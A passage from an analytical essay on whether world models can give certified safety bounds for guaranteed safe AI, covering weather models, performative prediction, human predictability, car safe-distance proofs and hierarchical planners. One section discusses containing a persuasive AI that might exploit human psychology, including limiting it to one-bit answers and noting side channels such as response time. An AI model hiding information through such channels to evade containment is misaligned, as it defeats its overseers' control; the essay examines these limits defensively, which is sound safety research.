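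The November proof is also encouraging for certified bounds. According to Tao, it builds an approximate solution numerically and then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. This is a kind of a posteriori error bound for a nonlinear equation. In a simple version, suppose x̂ approximately solves F(x) = 0 with a residual of size r. Let C be the size of 1/F′(x̂), and let K bound how quickly F′ changes. If 2C²Kr is at most 1, then an exact solution lies within 2Cr of x̂.

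For the equation x² − 2 = 0 and the guess 1.414, r is about 0.0006, C is about 0.354 and K is 2. The rule guarantees an exact solution within 0.00043 of the guess, and the actual distance is 0.00021. The fluid proof uses much more complex mathematics and covers only one specially constructed flow, so it gives no bound for the air in a warehouse. But it shows that nonlinearity alone does not rule out certified error bounds.

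### Do learned models acquire physical laws?

Nobody can derive the behaviour of a warehouse from particle physics, so developers might hope that a network will learn the relevant laws from data. These laws would be valuable because they would still hold in situations the training data do not cover.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this idea on planets. They trained a network on orbits until it predicted the planets' paths very accurately, then trained it further on a small data set to predict the force on the planet at each point. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should pick this up easily, because the force follows a simple rule in which it is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance. Instead, an automated search for a formula that described the network's predicted forces produced a nonsensical law.

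Planets follow a limited range of paths, so a network can learn to continue them without representing the forces involved. Its accuracy on planets is therefore little reason to trust its predictions for a spacecraft that fires its engines. The test is not conclusive, because the network might contain the law in a form that the extra training did not reveal. This matters little for certification, however, because nobody can prove a bound from a law they cannot extract.

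Weather provides a larger test, since AI models now often beat physics-based forecasts on average. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet, then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. They used five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each:

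| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All the data | Fairly good, though the storms are somewhat too weak |
| All but a random 25%, with strong storms kept | About as good |
| No tropical storms of Category 3 to 5 | Much too weak |
| No such storms in the western Pacific | Much better than with no strong storms anywhere |
| No such storms in the North Atlantic | Much better than with no strong storms anywhere |

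The networks trained without strong tropical storms forecast ordinary weather about as well as the others. But for Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of their forecasts had the storm weakening at first, and its central pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals in five days. (Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 corresponds to about 970 in these data.) Nearly all forecasts from networks trained on the full data, or on data with random removals, had the pressure falling below 970. Sun and colleagues stress that the failing networks gave no sign that anything was wrong. These networks would therefore fail Ghosh's acceptance test, which requires a model to signal when it cannot predict.

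These networks' training data included pressures that low, but only in storms outside the tropics, which get their energy in a different way. This is a problem for defining a learned model's validity domain, because a check that the pressure lies within the range of the training data could have passed these storms, although the forecasts were badly wrong. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the training data include storms driven by the same physical process, and judging that takes some knowledge of physics.

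Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts kept a balance that holds in real cyclones, between the inward pull of low pressure and the effects of the air's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre they did not, even when the network had trained on all the data. So the networks could forecast strong storms fairly well while violating a basic physical relationship.

### Record-breaking weather

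Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on events that broke the 1979–2017 records for their location and month. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The AI models mostly beat the European weather centre's physics-based model overall, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the record-breaking events at almost every lead time.

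The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft cap. They tended to make mistakes on the same events, which is another reason not to treat agreement between networks as a bound on their error.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison is unfair. The AI models in it produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which teaches them to predict an average. Suppose tomorrow will be either 36 °C or 42 °C with equal probability, and the record is 40 °C. Such a model should predict 39 °C, so it would not forecast a record despite the 50% chance of one. The physics-based model simulates one possible day and will sometimes predict 42 °C.

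Wessel and colleagues instead compared models that produce many possible forecasts. Two probabilistic AI models scored 21% and 24% better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble at predicting, three days ahead, whether heat records would occur over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for one AI model and 11–21% for the other. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records when researchers select the events afterwards, but the difference between the models is large. After the researchers corrected the physics-based ensemble statistically, only 9–16% of records were hotter than all its forecasts, although its overall scores on records were still worse than those of the AI models.

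This considerably weakens the case that AI models are worse at extremes. Zhang and Sebastian Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspected probabilistic AI models would have similar limits, but the new evidence suggests otherwise for heat. That evidence covers only one year and one kind of extreme. The records are also local, so a model can predict them without going beyond the temperatures in its training data from other places. London's record temperatures in July 2022, for example, would have been unremarkable in Seville. If the models trained on any data from after 2017, some of the events may not have broken the local records in their training data.

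Storm forecasts support a similar reading. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted it well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that networks could partly apply what they had learned in one ocean to another.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best model predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. However, both AI models tested on those storms underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The historical data that the models mainly learned from also understate peak winds, and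 some further training on better data had not removed the bias. Once the researchers set aside the errors in strength, the two models reproduced how wind and pressure vary together, so they seem to have learned part of the physics.

A newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, learned from both general weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it forecasts storm strength better than specialised regional models, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center now use it. Better data can therefore fix some of these errors. This is less encouraging for certification, because it suggests that the models' reliability depends on having seen similar storms. None of these tests of newer models repeated Sun and colleagues' removal experiment, so it is unclear how much better the models would do on a kind of storm missing from their data.

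### Three replies to the complexity objection

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model adequately. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, that dangerous AI would show that good models are possible, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world.

A verifier can take uncertainty into account, as in the (1 − ε)^n calculation, but someone has to justify the value of ε, and estimates of uncertainty can be wrong too. In Wessel and colleagues' data, the spread of the physics-based ensemble at short lead times was only 65–70% of what its actual errors required, even though a leading weather centre runs the ensemble, bases it on well-known physical equations and checks it against new observations every day. A world model for a new warehouse or a new kind of accident would have far less data for checking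 whether its ε was too small. Taking uncertainty into account therefore works where there are enough outcomes to check the estimates, or where a proof supplies them, but is much weaker for rare events.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many scenarios of losing control involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do this, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. This is a good answer to the claim that the world is too complex to predict at all. However, "sufficiently accurate" means something different for an agent than for a verifier.

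An agent needs only one plan that works. If it can make ten independent attempts and each has a 50% chance of success, it succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time, even though it cannot use its model to predict which attempts will fail. A verifier that has to keep the chance of an accident below one in a million cannot use a model like that. An agent can also watch what happens and correct its mistakes, so it may not need to predict far ahead.

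It may also be impossible to prove anything about the agent's model. The weather models show that a network can be good enough for forecasters to rely on without any certified bound on its next forecast. Richens and colleagues' method of inferring probabilities from an agent's choices is too imprecise for rare accidents. So a dangerous planner would show that accurate prediction is possible, but it would not supply a certified bound.

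Dalrymple and colleagues also extend the point that every safety strategy rests on assumptions. They argue that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no method can ensure it.

This is a fair reply to someone who rejects guaranteed safe AI in favour of testing alone. But showing that other methods share this problem does not show that guaranteed safe AI can solve it. Methods also differ in how much they need to assume. A fence between the robot and the workers requires a model of the fence and the robot's strength, whereas a guardrail that lets them share an aisle requires a model of how people move. And a system that nobody can prove safe may still be safe enough to use, particularly if its failures are minor and people can correct them.

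The history of bridges, which Dalrymple and colleagues use to support quantitative safety standards, fits this more modest view. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Engineers achieved this with approximate models, physical tests and generous safety margins. This is strong evidence that imperfect models can make the physical world much safer, but weaker evidence for certified bounds. A safety margin based on experience is an estimate of how wrong the model might be, and engineers could refine those estimates by studying the bridges that fell.

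## Whether human behaviour can be bounded

A bridge does not behave differently because an engineer has published a forecast of its load. People sometimes do change their behaviour in response to a forecast, which is one of several reasons to doubt that anyone could prove an error bound for a model of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. People differ, so a model that fits one person may be wrong about the next.
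2. People change. A worker who jumped at the robot's horn in January may ignore it by March.
3. People react to predictions and to the AI system's own actions, so using a model changes what it has to predict.
4. Some people are adversaries, who look for cases where the model is wrong and bring them about.
5. Therefore no error bound for a model of human behaviour can be both true and tight enough to use.

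The four premises are hard to dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so a million safe test miles might stop being good evidence about the next million. But the conclusion is doubtful, because a bound can limit the range of a person's possible actions without predicting which one they will take.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

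Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. In their simplest example, a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In their framework, each model θ produces its own distribution of outcomes, D(θ), and a model should be judged by how well it predicts the outcomes that follow from using it.

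"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same thing can happen with loans. Suppose that 70% of a high-risk group would default if the bank charged everyone the same rate. (The numbers are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) Suppose also that acting on a prediction raises the default rate by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. The bank learns from its old records, predicts 70% and sets its interest rates to match, and 74% default. The model fit the old records exactly, but its prediction was four percentage points too low for the first loans it influenced. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, both the prediction and the default rate settle at 75%.

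At 75%, the model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the outcomes it causes would not change it. However, the bank can reduce the error by predicting 83.3%, in which case 76.7% default. The prediction is too high, but the average squared error per applicant falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because a group that defaults more uniformly is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, call reducing error by fitting current outcomes "learning" and reducing it by changing the outcomes "steering". A developer who rewards a general-purpose world model only for accuracy could therefore end up rewarding it for making people more predictable.

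Retraining converges in the loan example because people react only mildly to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues define a sensitivity ε, which limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move when the model changes by a given amount. They prove that retraining converges if ε is small enough and the measure of error is well behaved. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously.

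With stronger reactions, there may be no stable prediction. For example, if workers see a forecast of at least 50% that an aisle will be crowded, they all avoid it and it stays empty. If the forecast is below 50%, they all use it and it becomes crowded. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100% forever, and every possible forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. The prediction "the aisle will be either crowded or empty" is still correct whatever the forecast, so a set of outcomes can be a valid prediction even when no single forecast is accurate.

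Sensitivity could even supply an error bound. If a new model's predictions are within a distance e of the outcomes under the old model, then they are within

e + ε × (change in the model)

of the outcomes under the new one. In the loan example, this allows an error of 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is exactly the error that occurred. So performative effects do not by themselves rule out a bound. The difficulty is in justifying ε, which has to limit everyone's reaction to every model the developer might deploy. The framework also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same outcomes, and workers who get used to a horn break that assumption.

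Adversaries make a small ε even harder to justify. In Perdomo and colleagues' loan simulations, applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, without becoming any more likely to repay. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests treating attacks on machine-learning systems in the same way. But applicants adjust their credit records gradually, whereas an attacker may switch to a completely different method after a small change in the model.

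In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a version of this problem, arguing that relationships estimated from past data can break down once a government uses them to set policy. For example, if unemployment has usually been low when inflation was high, a government might accept more inflation to create jobs. But once firms and workers expect the higher inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the jobs may not appear. Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. Guardrail designers could similarly rely on facts that hold whatever people expect, such as how fast a person can run.

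The same problem affects simulators, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, discuss in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Suppose a simulator matches the real accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion. A new policy has a one in 100 million chance of making a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include this reaction, because no car provoked it while engineers were checking the simulator, and its accuracy on the old policy would not reveal the omission.

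### How predictable people have proved

Some of the best evidence on predicting individual lives comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark.

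*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at one outcome, the child's school grades at age 15. The teams trained their models on the grades of 2,121 children and 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine. On children it had not seen, the best model had an R² of 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. Because R² is based on squared error, this model's typical error was only about 10% smaller than that from predicting the average.

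Results for the other outcomes are hard to compare with this one because some outcomes are much rarer than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 21% of the training families had experienced a layoff but only 6% an eviction. A model that predicted "no eviction" for everyone would be right 94% of the time but would identify none of the families at risk.

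Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were poor. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

(variation among people with identical records) + (error in estimating the average for those people).

More data or a better algorithm can shrink the second part but not the first. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term those grades covered he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. Another child's father died after the last survey. The records ended at age nine, so no algorithm could have found these events in them.

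These predictions were made six years ahead, so the results are weak evidence about how predictable a warehouse worker is over the next two seconds. But the first part of the error exists at short horizons too, because two workers can look identical to the robot's cameras when only one is about to drop a scanner.

Psychology experiments offer a shorter horizon and a more controlled setting. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. The tasks included choosing between slot machines and remembering letters. They held back 10% of the participants to test the model.

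Centaur's average score corresponds to giving the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised models from cognitive science and 56% for the same language model before this training. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. On a three-option version of a slot-machine task, which was not in its training data, the figure was 66%, compared with 38% for the specialised model.

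Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur as a rollout. On one task it earned an average of 54.1 points per run, close to the 52.8 that people earned. On another, its simulated participants showed the same mixture of learning strategies as the real population. So Centaur is a good model of what groups of people do in such experiments, but it predicts a particular person's next choice only modestly well.

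Other researchers have tried to model individuals. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one person so that it can answer questions as that person would. Two early tests were encouraging, with twins 85% and 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. However, both tests used well-known surveys and experiments that the models may have seen in training.

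Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, divided by the range of the scale:

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
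|---|---|---|
| Twin with the person's full answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Language model told only the person's demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. With a correlation of 0.20, using the twin's answer would reduce the typical error in predicting one person's answer by only about 2%, even after the best linear correction. Later twins may do better, since Peng and colleagues tested particular ways of building them, but hundreds of answers about a person were clearly not enough to predict that person's next one accurately.

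### Averages and individuals

Average behaviour is usually easier to predict than individual behaviour because individual differences partly cancel. Suppose that each of 1,000 workers independently has a 7% chance of stepping back when a robot sounds its horn. About 95% of the time, between about 54 and 86 of them will step back. A planner deciding how much aisle space to leave for the whole workforce can use that range. But when a robot is about to pass behind one worker, even a model with the exact probability can predict only that the worker will probably stay put.

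This cancelling depends on people acting independently. If a fire alarm goes off, all 1,000 workers may move at once. It also doesn't remove an error that the model makes for everyone. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answers differed from people's by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Hundreds of twins estimated an average about as well as ten real people did. An error bound for a group therefore needs its own evidence, which researchers can collect by checking predicted averages against new samples.

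### A set of behaviours for each person

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people with nondeterminism. The world model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the plan is safe for every combination of them. Ten workers with five possible behaviours each produce nearly 10 million combinations, though a verifier can often find the worst case without trying them all.

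A behaviour in this sense can be a whole way of reacting, such as "walks towards the robot whenever it slows down", and it can involve chance. If the set includes everything any worker might do, the bound holds even though workers differ and change, and even if one of them is trying to make the robot crash. Nobody has to predict which behaviour in the set will occur. This answers most of the argument at the start of this section.

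The set of human behaviours that the bound allows for has to be wide enough to include what people actually do and narrow enough to leave the robot some action it can take. Driving is a good test because engineers have written down such a set and worked out its consequences.

### A safe distance between two cars

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety, turns the legal idea that people owe each other reasonable care into rules that a computer can check. They don't try to guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. A car can avoid such positions only by staying off the road.

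The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the car behind travels at speed v_r and the car ahead at v_f. The model makes four assumptions:

- The car behind responds within a time ρ.
- During that time, it accelerates by no more than a_accel.
- After that, it brakes by at least a_own.
- The car ahead never brakes harder than a_front, and never reverses.

The smallest safe distance between them is then

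d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_own) − v_f² / (2 a_front),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car behind covers 15.4 metres before braking and reaches 31.5 metres per second, then needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe distance between them is about 83 metres.

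Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove that a car which always responds properly when the gap falls below this distance will never hit the car in front. Responding properly means braking by at least a_own after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each safe moment leads to another, so the proof holds for any length of time. The bounds on learned models in earlier sections weaken with every step because each prediction can add an error, but here the same assumptions cover every step. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

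The model assumes almost nothing about psychology. The proof holds even if the driver ahead is drunk, angry or deliberately testing the robot car, as long as their car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². This braking limit is the kind of fact Lucas's advice points to, because a driver's expectations do not change what the brakes and tyres can do.

### When the assumptions widen or fail

Wider assumptions make the model true more often, at a price. This table changes one assumption at a time, and estimates how many five-metre cars could pass in one lane each hour if all of them kept the safe distance at 30 metres per second:

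| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m | 1,090 |
| Car ahead may stop instantly | 139 m | 750 |
| Response takes 1.5 seconds | 141 m | 740 |
| Car behind may manage only 2 m/s² | 207 m | 510 |

At 30 metres per second, the common rule of staying two seconds behind the car ahead gives a gap of 60 metres and a flow of about 1,660 cars per lane per hour. A gap that allowed for the car ahead stopping instantly would cover anything that car could do short of reversing, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that it would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values for braking and other behaviour, so that everyone knows what to assume about others. That seems a sensible way to settle who is to blame for a crash, but a regulation cannot prevent a driver from braking harder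 than the assumed value.

Suppose a car keeps the 83-metre distance and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The car ahead stops 11 metres shorter than the model allows. If the car behind also performs as badly as the model allows, it hits the stationary car at about 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h). If it can brake at 8 m/s², it stops with about 50 metres to spare. A broken assumption therefore removes the guarantee without necessarily causing a crash, and designers who choose cautious values for the other assumptions get some protection beyond the guarantee.

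Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list many ways the assumptions can fail. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than about 10 m/s², but better tyres or upgraded brakes can raise that limit. The car behind may brake worse than expected because of worn tyres, overheated brakes, a downhill slope or a tight bend. They conclude that few people would want the car if one set of worst-case values had to cover everything from dry pavement to an icy hill.

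One proposal is to divide driving conditions into small domains, prove a safe distance for each, and treat only the car's identification of the domain as uncertain. The distances can then be short on a dry road and long on ice. The difficulty becomes recognising ice, which is easier to test than the behaviour of other drivers.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. It compares where the two cars end up, which is enough only if the car ahead can brake harder than the car behind. The original proof uses this condition, but the stated result omits it. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars need about 2.4 metres to avoid colliding partway through braking. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula. The mistake was easy to fix because the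 model was short and public, which supports the argument that written assumptions are easier to check than the hidden ones in a neural network.

The guarantee also covers only responsibility for accidents, not whether anyone gets hurt. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) formalises it as a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be responsible for an accident. Because some people will always drive recklessly, as the paper acknowledges, a passenger can still die in a car that follows every rule.

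### An AI that talks to people

Cars are a favourable case because the harm comes through physical motion, which has limits that engineers can measure. Specifying a set of behaviours for a person talking to a persuasive AI system is much harder. The system outputs text, the person may react by changing a belief or making a decision, and nobody has measured the limit on how far a text can change someone's mind, as engineers have measured how hard a car can brake.

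The problem matters to guaranteed safe AI because, according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the approach is partly aimed at AI systems that are no longer safe to talk to directly, since they might model and exploit human psychology. A sceptic commenting on the post asked for a sketch of how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", or a safety specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it.

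Either choice of set seems to fail. If the set includes the possibility that a person does whatever a message urges, a verifier can approve almost no messages, and the model is vacuous. If the set excludes that possibility, someone has to show that no message could have that effect on anyone. Testing a million messages on a thousand people would not show this, particularly when the system writing the next message is more persuasive than whoever wrote the test messages.

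Another commenter suggested a way to avoid modelling the mind in detail. They proposed assuming that people are safe from any attack carrying fewer than N bits of information, limiting the AI to sending one bit per use, and allowing at most N uses.

The one-bit limit comes from Ammann's post. Suppose a verifier proves that a proposed solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI then has two options, to give that solution or to decline, so it cannot hide a message in the solution, even if the solution is thousands of pages long. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice among solutions can carry.

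This cleverly turns a question about psychology into one about counting, and for suitable tasks it could greatly reduce an AI's influence. But it is very restrictive. Twenty one-bit answers can distinguish about a million messages. By a common rough estimate, English carries about one bit per letter, so a chatbot reply of 1,000 letters would use about 1,000 bits.

The commenter who proposed the limit also listed problems with it. Nobody knows a safe value of N, and the limit probably depends on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. An AI could send extra information through its response time or energy use. People's minds also respond to drugs, disease and other physical influences, which would need separate proofs.

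Bits also measure only how many different messages the AI could send, not how much harm each one could do. Unless a verifier has checked the answer, one false "yes" to whether a drug is safe could kill someone. The assumption about N therefore differs from the assumption about brakes, because engineers can test brakes and find that few exceed a certain force, but they have no theory that connects a number of bits to a limit on a person's reaction.

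Dalrymple and colleagues see a similar difficulty in specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. As an alternative, they consider requiring that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which depends on what is happening inside the AI rather than on what happens to people.

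Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways that don't average out over many people. Ammann also considers it unpromising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for safety to be formally specified. Ammann recommends it for power grids, supply chains and research processes, and argues that many narrow applications could together address a wide range of problems.

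The concession about individuals is slightly too broad. The safe-distance rule depends on what one particular driver does, yet it needs no averaging, because the driver can cause harm only through a car whose motion has known limits. A better dividing line is whether a person's influence on the outcome passes through something that engineers can bound. That is true of a worker walking towards a robot but not of a customer deciding whether to follow a chatbot's financial advice.

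A general-purpose world model would have to handle both cases. The sceptic under Ammann's post asked what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks whose solutions a verifier could prove correct and unique. The reply that proposed the N-bit limit gives no estimate. Mathematical problems with a single answer would qualify, but most letters, designs and medical advice would not, because many versions would be acceptable.

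## Hierarchical models that predict at several levels of detail

A model that cannot predict where a worker will step next may still predict something coarser, such as whether a robot will reach the loading bay within ten minutes. LeCun's proposal for long horizons relies on this. It stacks joint-embedding predictors so that each higher level drops more detail and predicts further ahead.

Experiments partly support the claim that dropping detail makes long predictions more accurate. The claim that it also lets us prove bounds on their error needs separate evidence and is much harder to establish.

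### How a plan at one level sets goals for the level below

LeCun illustrates hierarchical planning with a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level measures the distance to Paris and predicts that going to the airport and catching a plane will reduce it. "At the airport" then becomes the goal for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Latent variables at each level represent unknowns, such as the choice of airline at the top level and the traffic at a lower one. Guardrail costs apply at every level.

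Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, built such a hierarchy with up to four levels. (This is not the team that tested weather models on record-breaking events.) It works as follows:

1. The lowest level encodes each image into a latent state and learns to predict the next one from the robot's action.
2. Each higher level encodes the latent state below it into a more abstract one. In the main simulated tests, its predictions cover twice as much time per step, and it summarises the actions in between as a single macro-action.
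3. To plan, the top level searches for macro-actions that bring its last predicted state close to the goal.
4. The first state in that plan becomes a subgoal. The level below searches for actions that reach it, and translates its own predictions into the upper latent space to compare them with the subgoal.
5. The lowest level's actions move the robot, which then observes the result and plans again.

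Each encoder learns which details to drop by training together with its predictor, so details that are hard to predict over that level's time step tend to disappear. In a simulated maze, the higher levels lost the leg positions of a four-legged robot but kept its location. On two simulated manipulation tasks, where no part of the scene changed much faster than the rest, all levels kept roughly the same information.

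### Experiments with learned hierarchies

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a related system, HWM, whose levels share one latent space and differ only in step length. The paper includes a direct test of accuracy on held-out recordings of real robots. To predict two seconds ahead, the fine model took up to 16 steps and the coarse model took one. The fine model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds. This supports the accuracy claim, although the errors are measured as distances in latent space and averaged over familiar kinds of data.

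Hierarchies also complete more tasks. In this table, the first row is from H-JEPA and the others are from HWM:

| Task | Success with one level | Success with a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated four-legged robot in a maze | 18% | 73% |
| Real robot arm moves a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot arm moves a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm opens or closes a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulated block-pushing, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
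| Simulated large maze, most distant goals | 44% | 83% |

Better predictions explain only part of these gains. To move a cup, the arm must first make the scene look less like the goal image, so a one-level planner gets stuck on greedy shortcuts. A subgoal removes this problem even if the predictions are no better. Zhang and colleagues also planned with only the lowest-level model but measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space. The best version raised success in the four-legged robot's maze from 18% to 31% with the same short-step model making the predictions.

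Hierarchy does not always help. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added a coarse level to a trained one-level planner, LeWorldModel, and found that this alone did not improve long-horizon control. It attributes this partly to the planner choosing coarse actions unlike those in the training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses the term "model-induced fiction" for a subgoal that the robot cannot carry out. Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, replaced HWM's high-level search with a small network trained on recorded trajectories to propose subgoals. The success rate rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated benchmarks and stayed the same on the fourth. This fits the earlier finding that a planner's search favours plans whose results the model overestimates, which can happen at every level of a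 hierarchy.

These results are success rates and average errors, so none of them bounds the error of a particular plan. Such a bound would require a limit on how wrong the coarse model can be.

### The error of an abstraction

The quantity to limit is the error that a coarse model makes in one of its own steps. Let s be the real state in full detail, and let φ(s) be the coarse view of it, which might record only which aisle the robot is in. There are two ways to get a coarse description of what happens next:

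- Let the real world take its step, then take the coarse view of the result.
- Take the coarse view first, then let the coarse model predict the next coarse state.

The abstraction error for a given state and action is the distance between the true outcome probabilities and those the coarse model predicts. If a robot has a 93% chance of crossing an aisle within a minute and the coarse model predicts 95%, the error is 0.02 in total variation distance.

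A coarse model can have a small abstraction error and still be useless. If φ maps every state to the same coarse state, the error is always zero, but the model is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem when training on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room changes from one episode to the next. The encoder kept information about the room, which is easy to predict, and discarded information about the moving arm. The resulting planner did no better than leaving the arm still. They fixed this by adding a training term that made the network infer the arm's action from successive latent states.

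### Ten coarse steps against a thousand fine ones

Suppose a fine model has an error of at most 0.0001 per step. Errors add up over a rollout, so after 1,000 steps the total is at most 0.1. A coarse model could cover the same period in ten steps, each as long as 100 fine ones. Its total is lower only if each coarse step has an error below 0.01, but 100 fine steps already cost only

100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

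A developer could match that by running the fine model for 100 steps and discarding the detail, so having fewer steps is not an advantage in itself.

Predicting in coarser steps doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. A run of n error-free trials supports an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, so showing a rate of at most 0.0001 per fine step takes about 30,000 error-free fine steps. If each coarse step spans 100 fine steps, the equivalent limit is 0.01 per coarse step. Showing that takes about 300 error-free coarse steps, which cover the same length of time.

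Discarding irrelevant detail can bring a real gain, because ignoring detail never increases the total variation distance between two distributions and can reduce it a lot. For example, if nine tenths of the fine model's error is in workers' hand positions, which never affect the delivery, a coarse model could have an error of 0.001 per step and 0.01 in total.

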